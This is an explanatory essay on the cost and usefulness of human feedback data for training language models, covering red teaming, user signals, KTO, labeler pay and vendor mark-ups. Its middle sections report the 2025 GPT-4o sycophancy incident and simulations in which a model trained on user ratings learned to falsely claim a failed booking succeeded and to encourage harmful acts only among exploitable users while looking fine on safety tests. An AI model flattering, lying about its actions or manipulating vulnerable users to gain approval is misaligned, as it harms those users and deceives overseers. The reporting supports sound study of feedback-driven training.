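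Even a large random sample can fail to show which version of a model is safest. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a system to continue stories without injuring any character. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, blocked it if it seemed to contain an injury. The researchers tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 random examples, each labeled by at least two people. Of the 2,447 examples with an injury, three versions each missed two and the fourth missed three, which is too small a difference to identify the safest version. Even at ten seconds per label, the labeling would have taken over 550 hours.

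### Paying people to look for failures

The alternative is adversarial data collection, often called red teaming, in which people try to make the model fail and developers train it on the failures they find. Contractors took only 20 minutes on average to write an example that fooled Redwood's original classifier, or 13 minutes with the help of software.

The researchers then replaced about 11% of the classifier's ordinary training examples with adversarial ones. Most of these were paraphrases by GPT-3 of examples that people had written. The training set stayed the same size, so any benefit came from the kind of example, not the number. Afterwards, fooling the classifier took 44 minutes without the software and 26 minutes with it. The remaining failures also seemed milder to a researcher who rated them without knowing which version of the classifier they came from, but the sample was only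 ten failures per version.

This was progress, but a classifier that fails after 44 minutes of effort isn't safe enough for a task where one failure could be catastrophic. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier, they found worse failures than the contractors had. So the time it takes to find a failure depends on who is looking as well as on the model.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected failures on a larger scale at Anthropic for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In 38,961 conversations, 324 American crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from chatbots. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. They considered about 35% of their attempts successful, so each success took at most about 17 minutes and cost $4 to $5.

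Some of these successes are doubtful. When three other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on whether an attempt had succeeded was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49 for a yes-or-no verdict. Some workers also asked about weapons or drugs and may not have known whether the chatbot's instructions would work.

At every turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for harmlessness, then used that model to train chatbots by RLHF. Larger chatbots trained this way were harder to provoke than smaller ones, according to the reward model's scores. But the chatbots had been trained to score well on that same reward model, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size. Workers found it harder to provoke a chatbot when the reward model was used to select the least harmful of 16 replies,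 although often because the chatbot became evasive.

Adversarial collection has gaps in coverage too. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 workers produced 80% of the attempts, and some reused one formula to earn money faster. Nobody tried to misuse the chatbots' ability to write programs. The researchers had also found whole types of failure in their own informal testing that never appeared in the workers' data. Because the work exposes people to disturbing material, the researchers gave warnings and let workers choose their topics, and most workers said they enjoyed the task.

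Both experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and finding failures in current models may take much longer. Models can now do some of the searching, as simulated users did in the 2026 SIM-VAIL study.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 judgments of random conversations. The table shows the main trade-off:

| Judgments per conversation | Conversations | Margin of error on people's view of each | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 failure |
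|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | No useful estimate | 95% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 31 points | 26% |
| 100 | 300 | 10 points | 3% |
| 385 | 77 | 5 points | 0.8% |

One judgment per conversation is best for finding failures, even when labelers often miss them. If each labeler notices a failure half the time, 30,000 single judgments should catch 1.5 failures on average. Two judgments on each of 15,000 conversations would catch 75% of the failures in the sample, but the sample would contain half as many, so they would catch only 1.1 on average. A second judgment is more useful for removing false alarms from the conversations the first labeler flagged. As with expert ratings, single judgments are also a sensible default for training a reward model, because random errors partly cancel out.

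Errors that a whole group of labelers shares don't cancel out. Suppose a panel of labelers leaves out a group that makes up 30% of users. If support for an answer is 40 percentage points lower in that group than among other users, the panel's average will be 0.3 × 40 = 12 points too high, however many labelers it has. With 67 labelers, random error is already down to 12 points. After that, the developer would do better to spend money on recruiting people from the missing group than on adding labelers from the groups already covered.

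Repeated judgments are worth the cost for contested prompts and for test sets, but it isn't clear how many judgments each prompt needs. Aroyo and colleagues collected over 100 per conversation, partly so that researchers could find out how much a smaller panel would miss, but left that question to later work. A developer could start by collecting one judgment per prompt from a varied pool of people, have ten people judge each of a few hundred prompts, and pay for larger panels only on topics where those ten disagree.

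For rare failures, adversarial search gives far more examples for the money. Reading 30,000 random conversations takes 1,000 hours and would turn up about three failures. The same hours spent on adversarial search would yield about 3,000 at 20 minutes each, or 300 if today's models take ten times as long to break. But the three found by random reading would come from ordinary use, and the developer needs a random sample to estimate how often users encounter the problem.

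## Can users' behavior and later outcomes replace paid labels?

Users read far more of a model's answers than labelers do, and they often react. Someone who is told the wrong dose limit for a painkiller may click a thumbs-down button, reply "the leaflet says eight", or close the window. Developers can train on these reactions without paying anyone to produce them.

### What a product can record

| User signal | What it can become in training | What else it might mean |
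|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A single good-or-bad mark | She liked or disliked the tone |
| Choice between two answers | A preference comparison | She picked one to get on with her work |
| Complaint in the next message | A written comment | She has changed her mind about what she wants |
| Edit to the output | A correction | She made it sound more like herself |
| Accepting a suggestion | A good mark | She plans to fix it later |
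| Return visit | A good mark on the whole conversation | Habit, or dependence on the model |

Labelers follow instructions about what to judge, but users react for their own reasons. ChatGPT once asked Lambert to choose between two answers with nearly the same content, and OpenAI would have learned very little from his choice. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures per request, and their makers train on the user's choice.

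Software could also record unintentional reactions, such as reading time or, with a camera, where the user looks. These are even harder to interpret. A long pause over the dose could mean that she is reading carefully, doubts the number, or has stepped away.

### Training on a single mark

A thumbs-down on an answer doesn't come with a better answer to the same prompt, so a developer can't use it as a preference pair. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for using such marks, Kahneman–Tversky optimization. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

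The method first measures how much more likely an answer has become during training:

r = log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))

As before, P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the starting model. In the compact form that appears in *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual errors in reasoning models, the loss is λ minus the value of the answer. Written out, this gives

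loss = λ · (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a good mark

loss = λ · (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for a bad mark

Here z is the reference point, the average of r over the model's own answers. β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The weight λ can differ between good and bad marks, which helps when users give many more of one than the other.

Suppose Answer A gets a thumbs-down, with λ and β at 1 and z at 0. The loss starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when training has halved the answer's probability, and to 0.09 when the probability is a tenth of its starting value. The thumbs-down therefore has less effect on training once the model rarely writes the answer.

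Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single answers marked good or bad, then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on them. KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization, even without information about which answers had been paired. It could also match that method with up to 90% fewer good examples.

But in their tests, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to imitation for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a tie at those sizes isn't very informative. The marks also came from datasets of comparisons rather than clicks in a product, so the experiment shows that a developer can train a model on single marks, but not that users' marks are good training data.

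### Finding feedback in conversations

Users who never click a button may still explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such explanations in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains logs from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models. LMSYS came from a website where people compare models.

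The researchers read 34 WildChat conversations in full. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer, counting praise, complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. The same was true of 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search a much larger set of 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in about 13%. Automatic searches can miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the conversations they had read, it found 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

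Praise can also be misleading. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewards every praised answer would therefore reward some that the model should not have given.

Liu and colleagues also used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on the praise and complaints they had found automatically, then tested them on WildBench, a set of long, difficult requests. Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection. Mistral's rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat but hardly changed with LMSYS. These results are discouraging for a method that requires only a record of whether a user was pleased, although better detection of feedback might improve them.

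### Do complaints improve the model?

Users who complain may also say what they wanted, and developers can use that to write a better answer. *WildFeedback* did this for 20,281 cases. GPT-4 summarized what the user wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The new answer was then paired with the one that had annoyed the user, with the new one labeled as preferred and the old one as rejected. In the painkiller example, a new answer with the right limit would be preferred and Answer A would be rejected.

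Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval, an automatically graded benchmark. But Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback, and it scored 32.5%. About three-quarters of the improvement was therefore possible without user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher when trained on the pairs made without user feedback (40.6% against 39.4%).

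The users' wishes seemed to matter more on prompts from real conversations that had gone badly. On these, a Llama 3 model trained with user feedback beat one trained without it 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the value of the complaint from the value of a stronger model's help. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to WildChat prompts, sometimes with the complaint in view, and the two smaller models learned to imitate them. Both tests in the table use automatic grading, and higher is better:

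| Answers used for training | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, long requests | Mistral, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

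Using the complaints improved results on short questions but made them much worse on long requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Her correction is useful for her next recipe, but most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan dish. When they used a model to sort real feedback, it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

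### Are the tests unfair to user feedback?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that earlier studies underestimated feedback because automatic judges can't recognize the improvements. They asked two models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. The faults were either real ones that users had complained about or errors that the researchers had planted, such as a command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then checked whether each revision had fixed the fault:

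| Faults | Model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Small (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real | Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Real | Small (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and, without showing Gemini 3.1 Pro the feedback, asked it which of the two revisions was better. For the large model's revisions, Gemini chose the fixed version only 55% of the time for planted faults and 34% for real ones.

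The planted faults are fairly convincing evidence because people agreed well with the automatic check on whether a fault was gone (kappa 0.81). For real faults the kappa was only 0.24, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes there may be cases where the fault was never fixed. The check also asked whether a revision had addressed the feedback, which favors a model that has read the feedback.

This probably explains some of the poor results for user feedback, but not all of them. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's answers to LMSYS prompts, written with and without the user's complaint. The answers written with the complaint won 19% of the time, and 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint. So the original test was biased, but even the fairer one showed no advantage for using the complaint.

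### Using the next message without rewriting the answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on complaints without a stronger model, a reward model or a new answer. Suppose the model wrote "sixteen tablets" and the user replied "The leaflet says eight." The method shows the model this reply and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. Each word then receives the score

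A = log(P(word | conversation and reply) / P(word | conversation))

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier words of the answer. If the probability of "sixteen" drops from 0.6 to 0.06, its score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. Words that the reply doesn't affect score close to zero. The result resembles a labeler's mark on the faulty word, although nobody has marked anything. If the user changes the subject instead, nearly all the scores are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

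The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their main tests, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard technical prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the technical prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, its gains shrank and its technical score fell slightly below its starting score, to 13.4%.

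These gains are modest, but they came from conversations that people were having anyway. The method depends on users noticing the fault and replying. *WildFeedback* had to leave out about 6,000 of its roughly 20,000 conversations because they ended after one answer. The method would therefore miss a user who believed the wrong limit and went to take her tablets.

### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

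The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of the thumbs reward alone, so we don't know how much of the problem the clicks caused.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

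The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage, and the model had just been trained to get more thumbs-up. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model does better in such a test.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let bad behavior block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

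### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown in simulations that this could get much worse. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users simulated by other models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give low ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for agreeing with them, so it learned to encourage them.

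The researchers then made only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test would probably miss this, because if all of the 2% switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, approval would rise by two points and the new version would look better.

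The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into training didn't reduce the harmful behavior much, but made the model look better on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change, which suggests that OpenAI's new tests may not be enough alone.

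These results all came from simulated users, and the researchers wrote the exploitable ones to seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Exploitable real users would be harder to identify from a few messages. But the effect appeared in the simulations even when few users were exploitable, and products that remember past conversations give a model more information for identifying them.

### Asking again after the outcome

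A user usually clicks thumbs-up before acting on a model's advice, so the click records how well she expects the advice to work. A developer could instead ask her a week later how it turned out. Training on her later verdict would not reward a model for making bad advice sound good, provided she has discovered by then that it was bad.

Feedback given after an outcome can still come too early to reflect the harm. In one of Williams's simulations, users who were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette, acted on the model's advice and then continued the conversation. The simulation made the first experience pleasant, so these users gave better ratings, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

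A developer could avoid the wait by having a model predict the consequences and showing the prediction to a labeler before she judges the answer. This might help if she hadn't thought ahead, but her judgment would then depend on the prediction. For example, a model trained on data that wrongly lists sixteen tablets as a safe dose could predict that they will relieve the user's headache without harm.

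Neither the conversation datasets nor Williams's simulations contain real outcomes, such as whether a user recovered, passed an exam or regretted a purchase. Companies already assign users to different models at random in A/B tests, so they could measure these outcomes by contacting the same users later. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, the number of replies needed for each model is about

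n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with a bad outcome. If 10% of users regret following one model's advice and 8% regret following the other's, n is about 3,200. If one user in five answers the follow-up, the company has to contact 16,000 users of each model. That is feasible for a popular product. But if the harm is serious and rare, and the better model reduces it from one user in 10,000 to one in 20,000, n is about 470,000.

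Such a test can show which model is better without showing which answer was at fault. To train on outcomes, a developer also has to connect each outcome to an answer, but the outcome may have another cause. For example, a user's stomachache may have come from her dinner rather than from the model's answer.

### What users' signals cost

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Conversations about painkillers mention illnesses, sometimes those of relatives who never agreed to share anything. WildChat's users agreed to share their logs in return for free access, but a company that trains on ordinary conversations has to get consent in some other way. Follow-up makes privacy harder to protect, because the company has to keep the link between a user and her conversation to ask her about last month's advice.

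User signals also overrepresent people who bother to respond. Suppose 80% of users like an answer and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the other users click thumbs-down. Then 56% of the clicks are negative even though most users were satisfied. *WildFeedback* shows a similar imbalance, with 2.5 times as many conversations containing dissatisfaction as satisfaction. A developer can correct for this if she knows how often each group responds, but not for users who didn't complain because they didn't notice that the answer was wrong. Some users may also respond strategically to push the model toward harmful behavior, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell these users from sincere ones.

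Waiting for outcomes adds a delay that paid labels don't have. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A user asked about her health three months after getting advice would often be judging a version that OpenAI had already replaced. Her answer could still help train a reward model or show which kinds of advice go wrong, but it would come too late to stop the release of the version that advised her.

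## What would each kind of data cost to collect?

Users react to a model's answers for free, but the other kinds of data take up a labeler's paid time. A developer can estimate the bill with a simple formula:

cost = (N × h × w × k × m) / s + F

where

- N is the number of finished items the developer wants, such as labeled pairs of answers;
- h is the number of hours one labeler spends on one item;
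- w is the labeler's hourly pay;
- k is the number of people who label each item;
- m is the vendor's mark-up, i.e. how much the developer pays for each dollar that reaches a labeler;
- s is the share of the work that the developer keeps;
- F is the fixed cost of writing instructions, training labelers and building software.

Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to check 1,000 answers about medicines. Two pharmacists check each answer, and each spends six minutes on it and earns $100 an hour. The vendor charges $1.50 for each $1 it pays them, and the developer keeps 80% of the checked answers. To get 1,000 it can use, the developer has to order 1,250, which costs $37,500 plus the fixed costs. The pharmacists receive $25,000 of the $37,500.

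### What labelers earn

A typical AI trainer earns about $31 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("This is how much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI"), a Swedish report from September 2026. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, compiled the figure from job sites. In *Ai Training Expert Jobs*, ZipRecruiter, one of those sites, gives a higher average of $40.50 an hour for that job title in the United States in June 2026.

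Pay also depends on the task. Mercor's *What is an AI Trainer?* puts basic labeling at $12 to $25 an hour, and comparing answers or explaining decisions at $25 to $50. A written comment may therefore cost more than a simple mark even when it takes the same time.

Workers often report earning less. The Communications Workers of America, a union, worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, according to the union's report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The survey wasn't limited to people who train language models (one participant rated search results for Google), and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union's questions.

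Outside rich countries, pay is lower still. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $12.50 an hour for Swahili work in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that data workers in Brazil earn less than $2 an hour on average. So wages are probably not the main reason so much training data is in English.

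Experts cost several times as much as ordinary labelers. Mercor's page for experts listed an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS, with doctors at $110 to $250 and lawyers at $60 to $150. But Mercor's chief executive told a magazine that the average was about $125, and a version of the company's home page that seems to date from autumn 2026 lists $91. The company doesn't explain whether it averages over people, contracts or hours worked, and differences in method could account for much of the gap.

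The advertised range for doctors is at least plausible. Doctors report what they earn from evaluating AI on Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, and the median of 21 responses is $185. Rare specialties can cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics.

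### What the vendor adds

Most developers buy labels through a vendor, which finds and manages the labelers and checks their work. The best evidence on mark-ups comes from Mercor's financial documents, which The Information obtained for *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

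Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. A customer therefore pays about $1.50 for each dollar that reaches a labeler. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites a Bloomberg report that contractors receive 60% to 70%, which implies that a customer pays between $1.43 and $1.67.

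Part of the mark-up covers operating costs. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

The mark-up may also grow. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that the company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, these forecasts imply that customers will be charged about 1.85 and 2.3 times that pay. But Mercor gave investors these figures while raising money, and its customers could switch to a competitor or hire labelers themselves.

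The calculations below use 1.5 for ordinary labelers too, which is an assumption because Mercor mostly sells the work of experts and other vendors may charge differently.

### What gets thrown away

A small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers a batch every week for six weeks, according to Lambert. The labelers and the developer use the first weeks to work out what the instructions mean in practice, so the developer usually discards more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert doesn't give a percentage, but if the six batches are the same size and the developer throws away the first two, s is two-thirds and each usable item costs 50% more than if the developer had kept all six.

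Other projects give a rough idea of the range. In the DICES study of chatbot safety, 104 of 123 labelers (85%) did reliable work. Only about half of the clinicians' rubrics for judging medical notes passed their test.

A badly timed contract can also waste money. Developers have to book labelers in popular fields, such as mathematics and programming, weeks in advance. Lambert explains that if the training software isn't ready when the data starts to arrive, the team may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. He thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on data they never use to train a final model. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

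There are no good public figures for the fixed cost F, but it matters most for small projects. If instructions, training and software cost $50,000, they add $5 per item to a project with 10,000 items and $100 per item to a project with 500.

### Two budgets for the same 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 pairs of long answers, with the better answer chosen and the faulty spans marked. CH-Wang's annotators took 455 seconds per pair for this, so one label per pair takes 1,264 hours. The table compares the cost of using one ordinary labeler per pair with the cost of using three experts:

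| | One label at $31 an hour | Three labels at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling time | 1,264 hours | 3,792 hours |
| Pay to labelers | $39,000 | $421,000 |
| With a mark-up of 1.5 | $59,000 | $631,000 |
| If the developer also discards a third of the work | $88,000 | $947,000 |
| With $50,000 of fixed costs | $138,000 | $997,000 |

The last two rows rest on assumptions, but they show how far the final bill can exceed the price of the labels.

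The choice and number of labelers affect the cost much more than the kind of label. Experts at $111 cost 3.6 times as much as ordinary labelers, and asking three people instead of one triples the cost. Marking the spans adds 9% to the cost of a plain comparison, which is less than $5,000 in the smaller budget and about $50,000 in the larger one.

Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 57,000 usable pairs on the cheaper plan or 5,300 on the expensive one, if the developer discards a third of the work and pays the fixed costs separately. At Mercor's more recent average of $91 an hour, three expert labels per pair would cost $518,000 before discards instead of $631,000. This $113,000 difference, which comes from uncertainty about one vendor's average pay, is twice the cost of marking spans.

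### A price list

The next table applies the same two hourly rates and the 1.5 mark-up to each kind of data. The costs are for one label per item, with no discards and no fixed costs. "Measured" means a research team reported the time, or figures we can calculate it from. "Assumed" means the time is a guess. A dash means the hourly rate doesn't suit the work.

| Kind of data | One item | Time | Basis | Cost at $31 | Cost at $111 |
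|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | A pair of long answers | 7 min | Measured | $5.40 | $19 |
| Error-type labels | The same pair, with a choice and marked spans | 7.6 min | Measured | $5.90 | $21 |
| Correction | A one-paragraph answer, marked and edited | 6 min | Measured | $4.70 | $17 |
| Demonstration | A one-paragraph answer | 15 min | Measured | $11.60 | $42 |
| Written comment | 2 to 10 sentences on one answer | 10 min | Assumed | $7.80 | $28 |
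| Step labels | A mathematical solution, up to the first mistake | 5 min | Assumed | $3.90 | $14 |
| Step labels | A whole olympiad-level solution, with reviews | 2.5 hours | Measured | — | $416 |
| Step labels | An agent's task with 50 actions | 12.5 min | Assumed | $9.70 | $35 |
| Rubric | Criteria for notes on one medical appointment | 17.7 min | Measured | — | $49 |
| Rubric | A prompt, an ideal answer and detailed criteria | 3 hours | Assumed | — | $500 |
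| Expert harm label | One message and reply | 1.4 min | Measured | — | $3.90 |
| Judgment from a varied pool of people | The safety of one conversation | 2 min | Measured | $1.60 | — |
| Adversarial example | A text that fools a safety classifier | 20 min | Measured | $15.50 | $56 |
| User signal | A click or a reply | None | — | No labeler pay | No labeler pay |

The same kind of data can vary widely in price. Wu's labelers read four short answers and compared all six pairs in about 6 minutes, at 78 cents per comparison instead of $5.40. They had short texts and a reference answer to help them, and each answer they read counted toward three overlapping comparisons. A developer could therefore save more by shortening what labelers read than by simplifying the form they fill in.

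Harm labels could cost more than they appear to, because a dependable average for a single exchange could take seven ratings, or about $27. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study also earned about $177 an hour, well above the rate in the table.

The three-hour rubric is a guess based on the report by 科技迷M, which says such tasks take several hours. At $45 an hour, the starting rate for writers in an advertisement included in that report, the item would cost about $200 instead of $500. LexRubric's tasks cost about $177 each, so the lower figure seems realistic for some professions. One rubric can also be used to mark hundreds of answers, so the cost per answer is much lower.

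The assumed times can change a large budget considerably. Three comments on each of HelpSteer3's 82,000 answers would cost about $1.9 million at 10 minutes per comment, and half that at 5 minutes. NVIDIA may have paid less than either figure, because its labelers worked in over 80 countries.

Whether a kind of data is good value depends on both its price per item and how much a model learns from each item. A model may learn as much from one correction as from ten comparisons, or the reverse.

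### Does labeling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labeling cost AI companies about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as computing for the final training runs of top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They calculated the labeling cost by adding up the estimated revenue of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor.

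The two totals don't cover the same work. Vendors also label images for self-driving cars and sell data to companies whose models aren't on the list. The computing total includes only the last training run of each model, without the experiments and research that came before it. If half of the vendors' revenue came from these models, and earlier experiments doubled the computing bill, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 0.8, and labeling would be the smaller expense. Other errors would raise the ratio, since AI companies also employ labelers directly and buy from vendors that Zhu and Kang may have left out.

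Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is harder to believe. They calculate that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 and attribute this largely to Mercor's growth. But Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor was earning only $34.6 million a year at the end of 2024. Scale AI's revenue that year was about $870 million, a figure Zhu and Kang quote, so Mercor was too small to have multiplied the whole industry's revenue.

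They also give two case studies, which assume that each training example would cost $100 if a person labeled it:

| Model | Training examples | Labeling at $100 each | Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

By the formula, $100 pays for about 36 minutes of an expert's time at $111 an hour, or just over two hours at $31. That's a reasonable amount of time for a difficult problem with a checked answer. But the $100 figure is a guess about what the data would have cost if people had made it, and MiniMax didn't publish what it spent on labeling. The developers may have taken some examples from existing collections or had a model write them.

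Zhu and Kang point out that even if $100 were ten times too high, labeling would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as computing. This is correct, but the computing figures cover only the last stage of training. Nobody can build a language model from scratch for $360, so SkyRL-SQL must have started from a model that someone else had paid to train.

Their broader point, that human data has become a major expense, doesn't depend on these ratios. Foundation model developers paid Mercor alone about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October, four times its level at the end of 2025.

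### Scarce experts and aging data

The formula assumes that a developer can buy as many hours as it wants at the going rate. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's chief executive claims that demand for its experts is three to four times what it can supply. He has an interest in making them sound scarce, and the fall in the advertised average from $111 to $91 doesn't suggest a worsening shortage, although the mix of work may have changed.

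Shortages are more plausible in narrow specialties. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) describes a company building an AI tool to train people who care for dementia patients. Its labeling costs rose 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers. The company tried to save money by using healthcare students and college professors, who may handle routine questions well but could miss the subtle mistakes that specialists were needed to catch.

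Lambert notes that vendors favor large customers and famous names, so small or new companies may have to wait for data even if they can afford it.

Better models can make new data more expensive. Much expert work now consists of writing problems that the latest model gets wrong. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. If an expert has to write three problems to find one that the model still gets wrong, each useful problem takes three times as long to produce.

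Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes. Replacing a $5.40 comparison for each of five model versions costs $27 in total, more than the cost of two demonstrations. This somewhat overstates the cost, because old comparisons keep some value. Still, the data that is cheapest to collect once may cost more than other kinds to keep up to date.

### What labelers put up with

Labelers bear some of the cost of labeling through unpaid waiting time. In the CWA survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker was paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would lower that worker's effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would lower it to about $11.80.

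Work can also end without warning. Katya, a writer who found work through Mercor, told 科技迷M's source that she had been saving for an apartment deposit when her project stopped two days after she started. Managers canceled it within days. Infobae reports that a designer who labeled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended, and that the same job reappeared a few days later under another name at $16 an hour.

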